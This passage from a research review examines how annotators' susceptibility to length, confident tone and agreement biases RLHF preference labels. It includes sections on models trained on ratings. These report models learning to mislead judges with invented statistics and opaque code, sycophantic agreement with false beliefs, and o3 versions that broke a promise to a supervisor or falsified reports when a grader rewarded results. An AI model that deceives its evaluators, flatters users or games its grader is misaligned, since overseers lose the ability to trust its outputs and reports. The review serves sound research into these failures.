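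The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the advantage left after removing the effect of length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Length isn't always a superficial cue, because a longer legal memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses. Lengthening the weaker outputs may also have improved them.

The timings are another reason to suspect a shortcut. At 238 words a minute, someone can read about 460 words in 1.92 minutes. In half of the pairs, the longer output was at least 595 words longer than the shorter one. The lawyers saw each output in two comparisons, so they may not have needed to reread everything. Even so, many of the comparisons must have involved much skimming, and comparison may save time partly because the lawyers read less.

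Other rubrics might have done better, because these had two weaknesses. When the researchers compared two outputs on a single rubric item, the outputs tied about three-quarters of the time. If a memo earns a point just for mentioning a deadline, for example, a shallow memo scores the same as a thorough one on that item. The experts had also written the rubrics before anyone decided how the three quality levels would differ, so the items may not have covered the traits that Claude had varied.

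### Errors that an overall preference can miss

The quality levels in *JudgmentBench* differed in traits such as depth and nuance, not in planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better at catching a false statement. Rubrics could have an advantage because an item can direct the annotator to a particular fault. In the study by Friedman and colleagues, professionals approved many conclusions that contradicted the analysis directly above them. A rubric item asking whether the conclusion follows from the analysis would at least have prompted them to compare the two.

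The legal rubrics subtracted points for hallucinations (things the model made up), irrelevant material and other faults. When lawyers scored the outputs, these deductions made little difference to the ranking. When GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics, its deductions offset the extra points that the higher-quality outputs had earned, and leaving out the deductions brought its ranking much closer to the intended one. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether GPT-5.4 penalised good work unfairly or whether the longer outputs contained more mistakes, as longer persuasive messages often do, and the intended ranking ignored them.

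Some evidence from training favours rubrics. Yang and colleagues cite work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with a reward model built on preferences. They also note that a rubric leaves a record of why one output scored higher, so a company can check individual items later. A preference label records only the winner. If annotators chose an answer for its confident tone and overlooked a wrong dose, the label would not show it.

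Rubrics don't remove the effect of persuasive wording, however. Annotators who like an output overall tend to score it higher on individual items too, which psychologists call a halo effect. A rubric can also cover only the errors its writers foresaw. And when annotators score outputs one at a time, they lose an advantage of direct comparison, where persuasiveness that both answers share cancels out.

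Companies can combine the methods. InstructGPT's labelers ranked outputs and answered yes-or-no questions about each one, though the reward model was trained on the rankings. How well such questions catch errors depends largely on how specific they are. An annotator who is asked whether a medical answer is accurate still has to make the same judgment as before, and a persuasive answer can still influence it. If the annotator is instead asked whether the dose matches the one in a named reference, they have to look it up, and the answer's wording has much less chance to affect the result.

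## Audits of preference labels

Bonuses, training and rubrics all depend on annotators being able to form a view of an answer. Sometimes annotators have no view and still have to choose a label. Researchers audit preference labels to see how firm the judgments behind them are. They ask the same person the same question twice, reword it, or compare the labels with a more careful assessment of the same answers.

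### Settled opinions, constructed judgments and non-attitudes

In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans about a fictitious law, the Metallic Metals Act, and 70% gave an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse later called answers like these non-attitudes. People who have no opinion on a question often answer it anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

Converse used interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reasoned that if those who changed sides between the first two interviews had been guessing, their 1958 answers should be unrelated to their 1960 answers. On a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, the two sets of answers were very nearly unrelated.

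Someone with a settled opinion gives much the same answer whenever and however an interviewer asks. A constructed judgment falls between a settled opinion and a non-attitude: the person forms it on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, people sincerely judge a medical treatment differently depending on whether they hear that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die.

Persuasive wording is a particular risk for constructed judgments, because it can affect which considerations come to mind. A non-attitude is less of a problem if the annotator picks at random, since random choices favour neither answer. But an annotator with no opinion about the content may choose the longer answer, like the inattentive annotators in Xing's model.

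A vague survey question can make a stable opinion look unstable, so unstable answers don't prove that people lack opinions. Freeder, Lenz and Turney report in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* that researchers agree that policy opinions in surveys are unstable but disagree about whether the instability is real. According to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, that question has been open for at least 75 years.

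### Asking the same annotator again

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies these distinctions to annotators and proposes four checks. An annotator with a genuine preference should give similar scores to the same item on different days and to two wordings of the same item. The annotator should also choose the same answer from a pair regardless of the order, and judge items that raise the same issue consistently. These checks would not detect that two annotators were each consistently applying a different meaning of "helpful", such as "informative" and "emotionally supportive".

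In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They classed another 14 as constructed judgments. In one of these, an annotator gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other.

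The 57% doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected these cases for their conflicting scores. Their broader count is also hard to interpret. It includes 136 pairs of conflicting scores for near-identical prompts, but the replies were identical in only 65 of them, and giving different scores to different replies isn't inconsistent.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their own preferences, though from a very small sample. Ten people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but that difference could be due to chance. People could also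 answer "about the same", so some may have become indifferent rather than switched to the other reply.

If we ignore that option, a person whose choices each match their usual preference 80% of the time would be expected to make the same choice twice 68% of the time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Pairs of InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but some apparent disagreement between annotators may come from inconsistency in each annotator's own choices.

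Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a \$5,000 project would cost only \$250. Existing public data rarely allow this check, partly because the data don't reliably identify who gave each label, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The check also can't detect persuasion, because an annotator convinced by a wrong answer on Monday will probably be convinced again on Thursday and give the same label.

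### Leaving out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall verdict. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI were, rather than its replies, on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, an annotator's scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

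For the main analysis, the researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's scores. Leaving out the annotators with high variation changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

In a simulation described in an appendix, the researchers drew panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so leaving out the others makes a panel stricter.

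A stricter panel isn't necessarily more accurate, because the measure counts all variation within a theme as inconsistency, even when the requests really differ. For example, a stalker's request for a home address and a question about privacy law might both fall under privacy. The measure would then count an annotator who sensibly gave the first 90 and the second 20 as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such annotators would improve a reward model.

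Nobody was trying to persuade these annotators. If one panel labels answers in plain wording and another labels answers in persuasive wording, a difference of this size could therefore reflect who was on each panel rather than the wording. Researchers can rule that out by assigning annotators to the two wordings at random.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time and often gave detailed reasons for picking a face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

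Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with a rating task and, separately, with AI judges. In the rating task, fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot replies from Bai and colleagues' dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants a single reply on a new page, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. Four times per person, it was the reply they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without objection.

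| What the participant's explanation described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The reply they had chosen | 34.5% |
| The reply they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 35.5% |

Participants were probably less oblivious than the 91% figure suggests. More than a third of the explanations still fitted the original choice, so those participants seem to have remembered what they liked and either didn't read the new page closely or didn't bother to object. Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the other reply. In one of these, a participant who had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil praised the other reply, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

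Many participants may also have had only weak preferences to begin with. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

The unnoticed swaps, which Wu treats as a sign that labels are unreliable, are weak evidence that persuasion can change labels. Nobody argued for the other reply, and the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary rating task would already have recorded the label. Wu also didn't let people choose again, which would have shown whether defending the rejected reply had changed their minds. Earlier research that Wu cites suggests it might have, since some people's voting intentions shifted after researchers secretly reversed their answers to a political survey.

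Some companies ask annotators to explain their choices so that a supervisor can check them, but the experiment casts doubt on this common safeguard. Wu found that explanations written after an unnoticed swap were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a supervisor couldn't tell them apart by length or writing time.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Stable labels can still be wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, an early study, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed how confident wording hides errors. They had five language models of the time write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write authoritatively in some cases and cautiously in others. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors and other faults. Because a change of tone might also change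 the number of real errors, the researchers themselves checked a sample of roughly 60 outputs for each version.

| Instruction to the model | Outputs that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Outputs that the authors found factually wrong | Minimum share of wrong outputs that crowdworkers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

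The last column follows from the other two if the sample is typical. It is a minimum because it assumes that everything the crowdworkers marked was wrong. In signal detection terms, the false approval rate for authoritative outputs was at least 91%.

The percentages are rough because only a handful of the cautious outputs in the sample contained errors, and the authors acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious outputs also differed in more than tone. They tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, so there was less to check. Even so, the contrast is large, and it appeared among people whose explicit task was to find errors.

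When other crowdworkers scored the outputs for overall quality, their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the outputs seemed. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues also found signs of the halo effect, which can distort rubric scores. They included some outputs that the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers were more likely to mark these as factually wrong, apparently because the answers were irrelevant, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

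### Longer answers and clinical safety

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between answers to medical questions. More than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had enough data to compare the clinician's preference with their own scores.

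| Score of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' study, clinicians who saw a difference in safety between two answers preferred the safer one 93% of the time, so their preferences reflected their own view of safety fairly well. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the preferred answer was no safer in 46.0% of comparisons, but nearly all of those were ties, in which the clinician considered both answers equally safe and had to choose on other grounds.

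The 4.0% counts only cases where clinicians preferred an answer that they themselves considered less safe, whether or not they were right. It leaves out cases where a persuasive answer leads a clinician to overlook a dangerous omission, and so to both prefer the answer and score it as safe. To find those errors, someone else would have to check the answers, as Hosking and colleagues did.

Preferred answers were also longer than rejected ones. Differences in length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did, scoring 0.59 and 0.55 respectively on a measure of fit where zero means no improvement over guessing. Together, the two sets of features scored only 0.73, so they must overlap a great deal, as clear and complete answers were often accurate and safe too.

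Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but a longer medical answer or legal memo may really be better. However, longer answers received failing scores for accuracy and harmlessness about twice as often as shorter ones. One explanation is that models write more about difficult cases, where they also make more mistakes.

An audit of existing answers can't separate these possibilities, because length, difficulty and quality vary together. It can show that clinicians prefer longer answers, but not that they would prefer a padded version of the same answer. To test that, researchers need two versions of each answer with the same medical content but different lengths or tones. The lengthened legal outputs in Yang and colleagues' study came close to this.

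### What a label is for

Whether a label is mistaken also depends on its purpose. Coyne distinguishes three purposes:

- **Extension:** Annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for.
- **Evidence:** Annotators help the designers find out something, either about the facts or about what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** Annotators decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature.

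The table gives Coyne's examples and adds what each purpose implies for persuasion.

| Purpose | Example | Persuasive wording causes an error if it leads annotators to |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the AI sound excited or neutral? | Choose what the designers would reject |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Approve a false answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Judge differently from the community |
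| Authority | Should the AI take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Decide on the basis of deception or manipulation |

Suppose an annotator approves a reply because of its warm tone. The label is correct if the question is how the AI should sound and the designers also like warmth. But if the question is whether a dose is right and the reply gives the wrong one, the label is an error, even if the designers would have made the same mistake. Comparing annotators' labels with the designers' own would not reveal an error they share. If annotators are meant to represent public taste, they should be as susceptible to charm as everyone else, so an annotator who has grown tired of flattery after a thousand replies is a worse guide than a newcomer.

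How to interpret the 18.6% of harm verdicts that changed in PluriHarms also depends on what the annotators are for. Leaving out people with erratic scores may be reasonable if annotators are supposed to provide evidence about which requests are dangerous. But if they are supposed to represent the public, leaving out the more lenient half excludes people who have thought about the question and disagree.

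An ordinary preference label combines an annotator's judgments of a reply's facts, tone and politics. Coyne recommends rating each quality in a separate task, with its own annotators and instructions. Researchers could then look for persuasion errors by counting false approvals in the factual task.

Most attitude-change experiments use political issues, which are closer to the questions on which Coyne would give annotators authority. A representative panel that changes its mind after hearing a good argument hasn't made a mistake.

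## Experiments that train models on ratings

A weakness that shifts annotators' choices by two or three percentage points would count as a small effect in an attitude-change experiment. Training can make such an effect larger because it repeatedly selects outputs by their score. Several research groups have trained models on ratings, or on substitutes for them, and checked what the models learned.

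### What selection does with a small effect

Suppose that an annotator's approval of an output is the sum of its quality and its persuasive appeal, which might come from a confident tone. Across a model's outputs, quality and appeal are unrelated and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The model writes 16 outputs for each request, and the company keeps the one with the highest approval.

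The best of 16 draws from a normal curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Approval has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$, so choosing the best of 16 raises it by about 1.97. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), this gain divides between true quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Here quality has a variance of 1 and appeal, the noise, has a variance of 0.25, so four-fifths of the gain is quality (1.58) and one-fifth is appeal (0.39).

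The average winner has more appeal than 78% of the outputs the model writes, though nobody asked for more appeal. The company will also overestimate its progress, because approval rose by 1.97 and quality by only 1.58. But selection mostly did what the company wanted. If appeal had not influenced the annotators, quality would have risen by 1.77, only 0.19 more.

Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs raises quality by 2.90 and appeal by 0.72. Under these assumptions, quality rises more slowly because of the annotators' weakness, but it never falls, however many outputs the company chooses from.

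### When selection stops improving quality

When a model already answers about as well as it can, its outputs differ little in quality, so selecting among them mostly increases appeal. If the standard deviation of quality in the example falls to 0.25, the best of 16 outputs gains 0.20 in quality and 0.79 in appeal, even though the annotators are no more susceptible than before. The same happens when outputs differ in quality but the judge can't see the difference.

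Appeal may also go together with error, as when longer answers contain more mistakes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give quality's share of the gain in that case:

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + c}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_a^2 + 2c}$$

Here $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are the variances of quality and appeal, and $c$ is their covariance, which is negative if appealing outputs tend to be worse. In the original example, a correlation of −0.5 does little harm. Quality still rises by 1.53, and appeal doesn't rise, because an appealing output is usually too low in quality to win. But if quality has a standard deviation of only 0.25 and the correlation is −0.7, approval rises by 0.65 while quality falls by 0.12. Appeal that comes with errors therefore does the most harm when outputs differ more in appeal than in quality.

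The third exception is heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a normal curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated choosing the best of up to 65,536 outputs. When the errors in the score followed a normal curve, quality kept rising as the number of outputs grew. When the errors followed a Lévy distribution, which often produces enormous values, quality never rose noticeably, because the chosen output was the one with the largest error. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which quality falls to its minimum as the score rises. Unlike an annotator's mark from 1 to 7, a reward model's score has no upper limit, so an odd output can get a huge score that no annotator would have given it.

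These exceptions occur in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in which true quality did not keep rising with the score, so at least one assumption of the simple example must have failed.

### The same judges before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes wrong answers harder to catch. People judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF on two tasks with checkable answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

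For the passage questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models in separate runs. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human labels to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one judge and another.

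The judges were much like annotators. The 35 who judged passage questions came from Upwork, and many were teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. All the judges had completed a practice round, after which the researchers dropped people who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. Accurate judges also earned more, with a correct verdict on a passage question paying \$3 and a wrong one \$1.50.

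| Reward used in training | Change in approval, points | False approval rate, before → after | Judges' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The false approval rate rose by up to 24.1 points on the passage questions and by 18.3 points on the programs. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because judges used the full three minutes on passage questions in both conditions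 and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

The judges must have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. About half of the model's answers to the passage questions were right, and with such a mix, leniency alone hardly changes the overall error rate. But that rate rose clearly, and in one case it exceeded the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

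The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. Programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test that its judge wrote. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first one the judge tried.

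For comparison, the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead. Those models answered more questions correctly, and their false approval rate rose much less. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused most of the increase, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the model and the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that it had withheld important information during training. On the passage questions, the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. Going by GPT-4o's assessment, this left out information needed to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Neither reward model saw the passage at all. (The list of training inputs in the appendix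 to Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't include it either.)

The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't detect when it had, but training could still improve the argument given for an answer. In terms of the selection example, appeal could vary freely while quality could hardly vary in any way the reward model could detect.

Chandna and colleagues first repeated the training run that used the general reward model and again saw the reward rise while accuracy slipped. Their trained models settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. In this version, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

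To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full passage had helped. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions had been enough to remove the original decline. The researchers did not test these two changes separately. They conclude that the original result is fragile, which seems fair. However, flat accuracy doesn't rule out that wrong answers had become more convincing, and testing that would have required new human judges.

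They did not repeat the human study, the run with the task-specific reward model or the training for the programming task. For programming, they checked the starting model's accuracy and measured how much text the experiment's code cut off. About a third of the problem descriptions had been too long, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the increase in false approvals on that task. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, a danger one of them had earlier studied with user feedback. But they object to using this experiment as evidence of how often that happens in standard RLHF.

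In reply, the original authors say that the reward model's flaws were deliberate. Real judges with little time can't check a long document either, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage imitates their situation. They never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They add that popular training software often truncates texts, though they accept that the largest companies may be able to avoid this. They still consider the deception of human judges unintended, but acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

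The argument about hurried judges has some support, since Google's contractors reportedly had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. But even in three minutes, a judge who has the passage can look up at least one quotation, while the reward model could not look up any. The results on passage questions are therefore better evidence about rewards that can't detect the truth than about RLHF in general. Many real requests may have the same problem, for example when an annotator rates a summary without having the report it summarizes.

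The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the reward did measure part of what mattered. But that result comes from ten judges, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reward also came from a program that imitated how people check code, so the best remaining evidence that training on ratings misleads judges comes from simulated ratings rather than human ones.

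### How preference labels increase sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preference labels makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between the reward $r$ and the penalty for departing from the original model, the frequency of agreement changes by

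$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

The covariance is taken over the replies of the original model, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $Z$ is a positive number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with the highest scores. When training is weak, sycophancy increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones.

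Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 10% of its replies, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.05 points above every correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means annotators choose the agreeing reply 51.2% of the time, a bias too small for most attitude-change experiments to detect. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of agreement by $e^{0.05/0.02} \approx 12$, and the model would agree 58% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the actual increase would be smaller.

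How often the original model agreed matters as much as the bias, because selection has little to amplify in a model that reliably sticks to what it knows. If the original model had agreed in only 0.1% of its replies, the same reward would raise the rate to just 1.2%.

The bias doesn't necessarily appear when most annotators prefer agreement. If annotators mildly prefer agreeing replies in most comparisons but overwhelmingly reject them in a few, correcting replies can still have the higher average score.

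Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

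The truthful reply therefore got the higher reward on most questions. The 30% to 40% figure is also only a rough guide to real use, because the model wrote the replies under instructions to agree or disagree, and the reward models used by large companies may differ from the public ones.

The theory doesn't explain why annotators would favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may find it supportive, or may share the user's misconception. If they share the misconception, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues don't test this conjecture, but it gives a reason for the concern about who should do the rating, which Lambert traces to Schulman.

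They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement from becoming more common than before training. They prove that this changes the result of training less than any other way of meeting that condition. But the company has to know which beliefs are false, and it may not know this for the questions where annotators are easiest to mislead.

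### Sycophancy without a biased judge

A model can become sycophantic even when the reward never favours agreement. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, such as "Another person suggested D", and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right.

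When suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a random guess, so a model that is bad at arithmetic earns more reward by following it.

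Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation to describe how training changes a model's outputs. Biologists use the equation to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. At each training step, the average level of a trait across the outputs changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which each output's probability grows. A trait can therefore spread because it tends to accompany success, even if it does not cause that success. They call this hitchhiking, and their calculations closely matched the changes they measured.

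The experiment used a tiny model doing sums, so we can't infer much about commercial chatbots from the size of the effect. But it does give a reason not to conclude that annotators rewarded agreement just because a chatbot agrees with users more after training. Users are often right, so agreement may have increased along with correct answers.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

In the experiments so far, training made particular features more common. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and then doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

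Normally the grader and the developer have the same preferences, so a model's behaviour can't show which one it is following. The researchers separated the two by training copies of the model on invented articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In another copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference has more influence.

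Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew from the early to the late versions. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed on the other two. Influence changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

The researchers also applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

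| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model was more honest than the early one when the documents described a grader that valued honesty, and far less honest when they described one that valued results. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

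The study covers a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The graders were automated, so the results don't show that models learn to please human annotators. If they do, a model could use what it has learned about its judges to be careful with an expert and merely persuasive with someone who can't check the answer, and tests with careful judges would miss the problem. A fixed habit, such as a confident tone, is different because a company can train its annotators to discount it.

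### From susceptible judges to misleading models

Attitude-change experiments measure how people respond to fixed messages. Training experiments also measure how the messages change when those responses, or imitations of them, are used as the reward. This change depends on factors that no attitude-change experiment varies, such as how much a model's outputs differ in quality, whether the reward reflects those differences, and how strongly training favors outputs with higher rewards. On the passage questions, accuracy stayed at about 50% in one set-up and rose to 72% in another. Measurements of how easily people are persuaded could not have predicted which result each set-up would produce.

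Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model rewarded opinion change directly, so even their experiment could not have shown whether a model learns to persuade when it is rewarded for good answers.

A better experiment would combine the two approaches. Working annotators would all label the same answers, but only half of the annotators would see the source document. Researchers would train a current model on each set of labels and have new judges assess its answers from before and after training. This experiment would not need a large company's budget. Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours, and each of Chandna and colleagues' corrected training runs took about three days on eight graphics processors.

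## Feedback from ordinary users as a reward signal

Companies also collect ratings from people they have neither hired nor instructed. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and some companies train their models on the clicks. Users click in conditions closer to those of a persuasion experiment than to those of a rating task, so persuasion findings should carry over to users more easily than to annotators.

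### How a thumbs-up compares with the two kinds of study

| | User's thumbs-up | Attitude-change experiment | Rating task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Untrained | Untrained | Often screened and trained |
| Question | The user's own | Usually assigned, sometimes the participant's own problem | Usually a stranger's |
| Format | Conversation | Usually a conversation | Usually finished outputs |
| Criteria | None | None | Written instructions or a rubric |
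| Pay | None | A fee that rarely depends on the answers | Wages, sometimes with checks on quality |
| Checking facts | Up to the user | Not required | Sometimes required, often with little time |
| Responding | Optional | Required | Required |
| Stake in the answer | Often real | Usually small | Usually none |
| Chance of learning later that it was wrong | Fairly good | Poor | Poor |
| What researchers or companies record | Approval | Change of opinion | Approval |

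Users have no guide that defines "helpful", and nobody asks them to look anything up before they rate a reply. They have often spent several turns with the model, which gave it time to answer their doubts and add more claims. They also rate each reply on its own, so its persuasiveness fully affects the rating, whereas in a comparison of two similarly persuasive replies the effect would cancel out.

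The later rows of the table show where users differ from participants in an experiment. Someone asking about their own medicine has more reason to be careful than someone asked for an opinion on plastic bags. A programmer can run the suggested code, a better test than most annotators have time for. But many errors appear only after the user has rated the answer. A person who gets bad tax advice in March may not hear from the tax office until October, and few people will go back to an old conversation to change their rating.

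### Who clicks

Most users never rate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on Love reactions, which users give by holding a finger on a reply and choosing a heart. About one reply in a thousand got a Love reaction.

Such a small sample can misrepresent what users think. If 900 of 1,000 users like a reply, but only 1% of them click thumbs-up while 10% of the other users click thumbs-down, the company receives nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. These rates also vary with the conversation. If they were the same for every reply, better replies would still get better ratios, and the distortion would do little harm. At Meta, love reactions were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and chats in which people bonded with the AI, and many came at the end of a conversation. A model trained on these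 reactions learns mostly from the people and moods that produce them.

Researchers running an attitude-change experiment ask every participant for an opinion at the end, so they don't have to account for who chooses to respond. Even a perfect measurement of how much a message changes people's opinions would not predict which of them will press a feedback button.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

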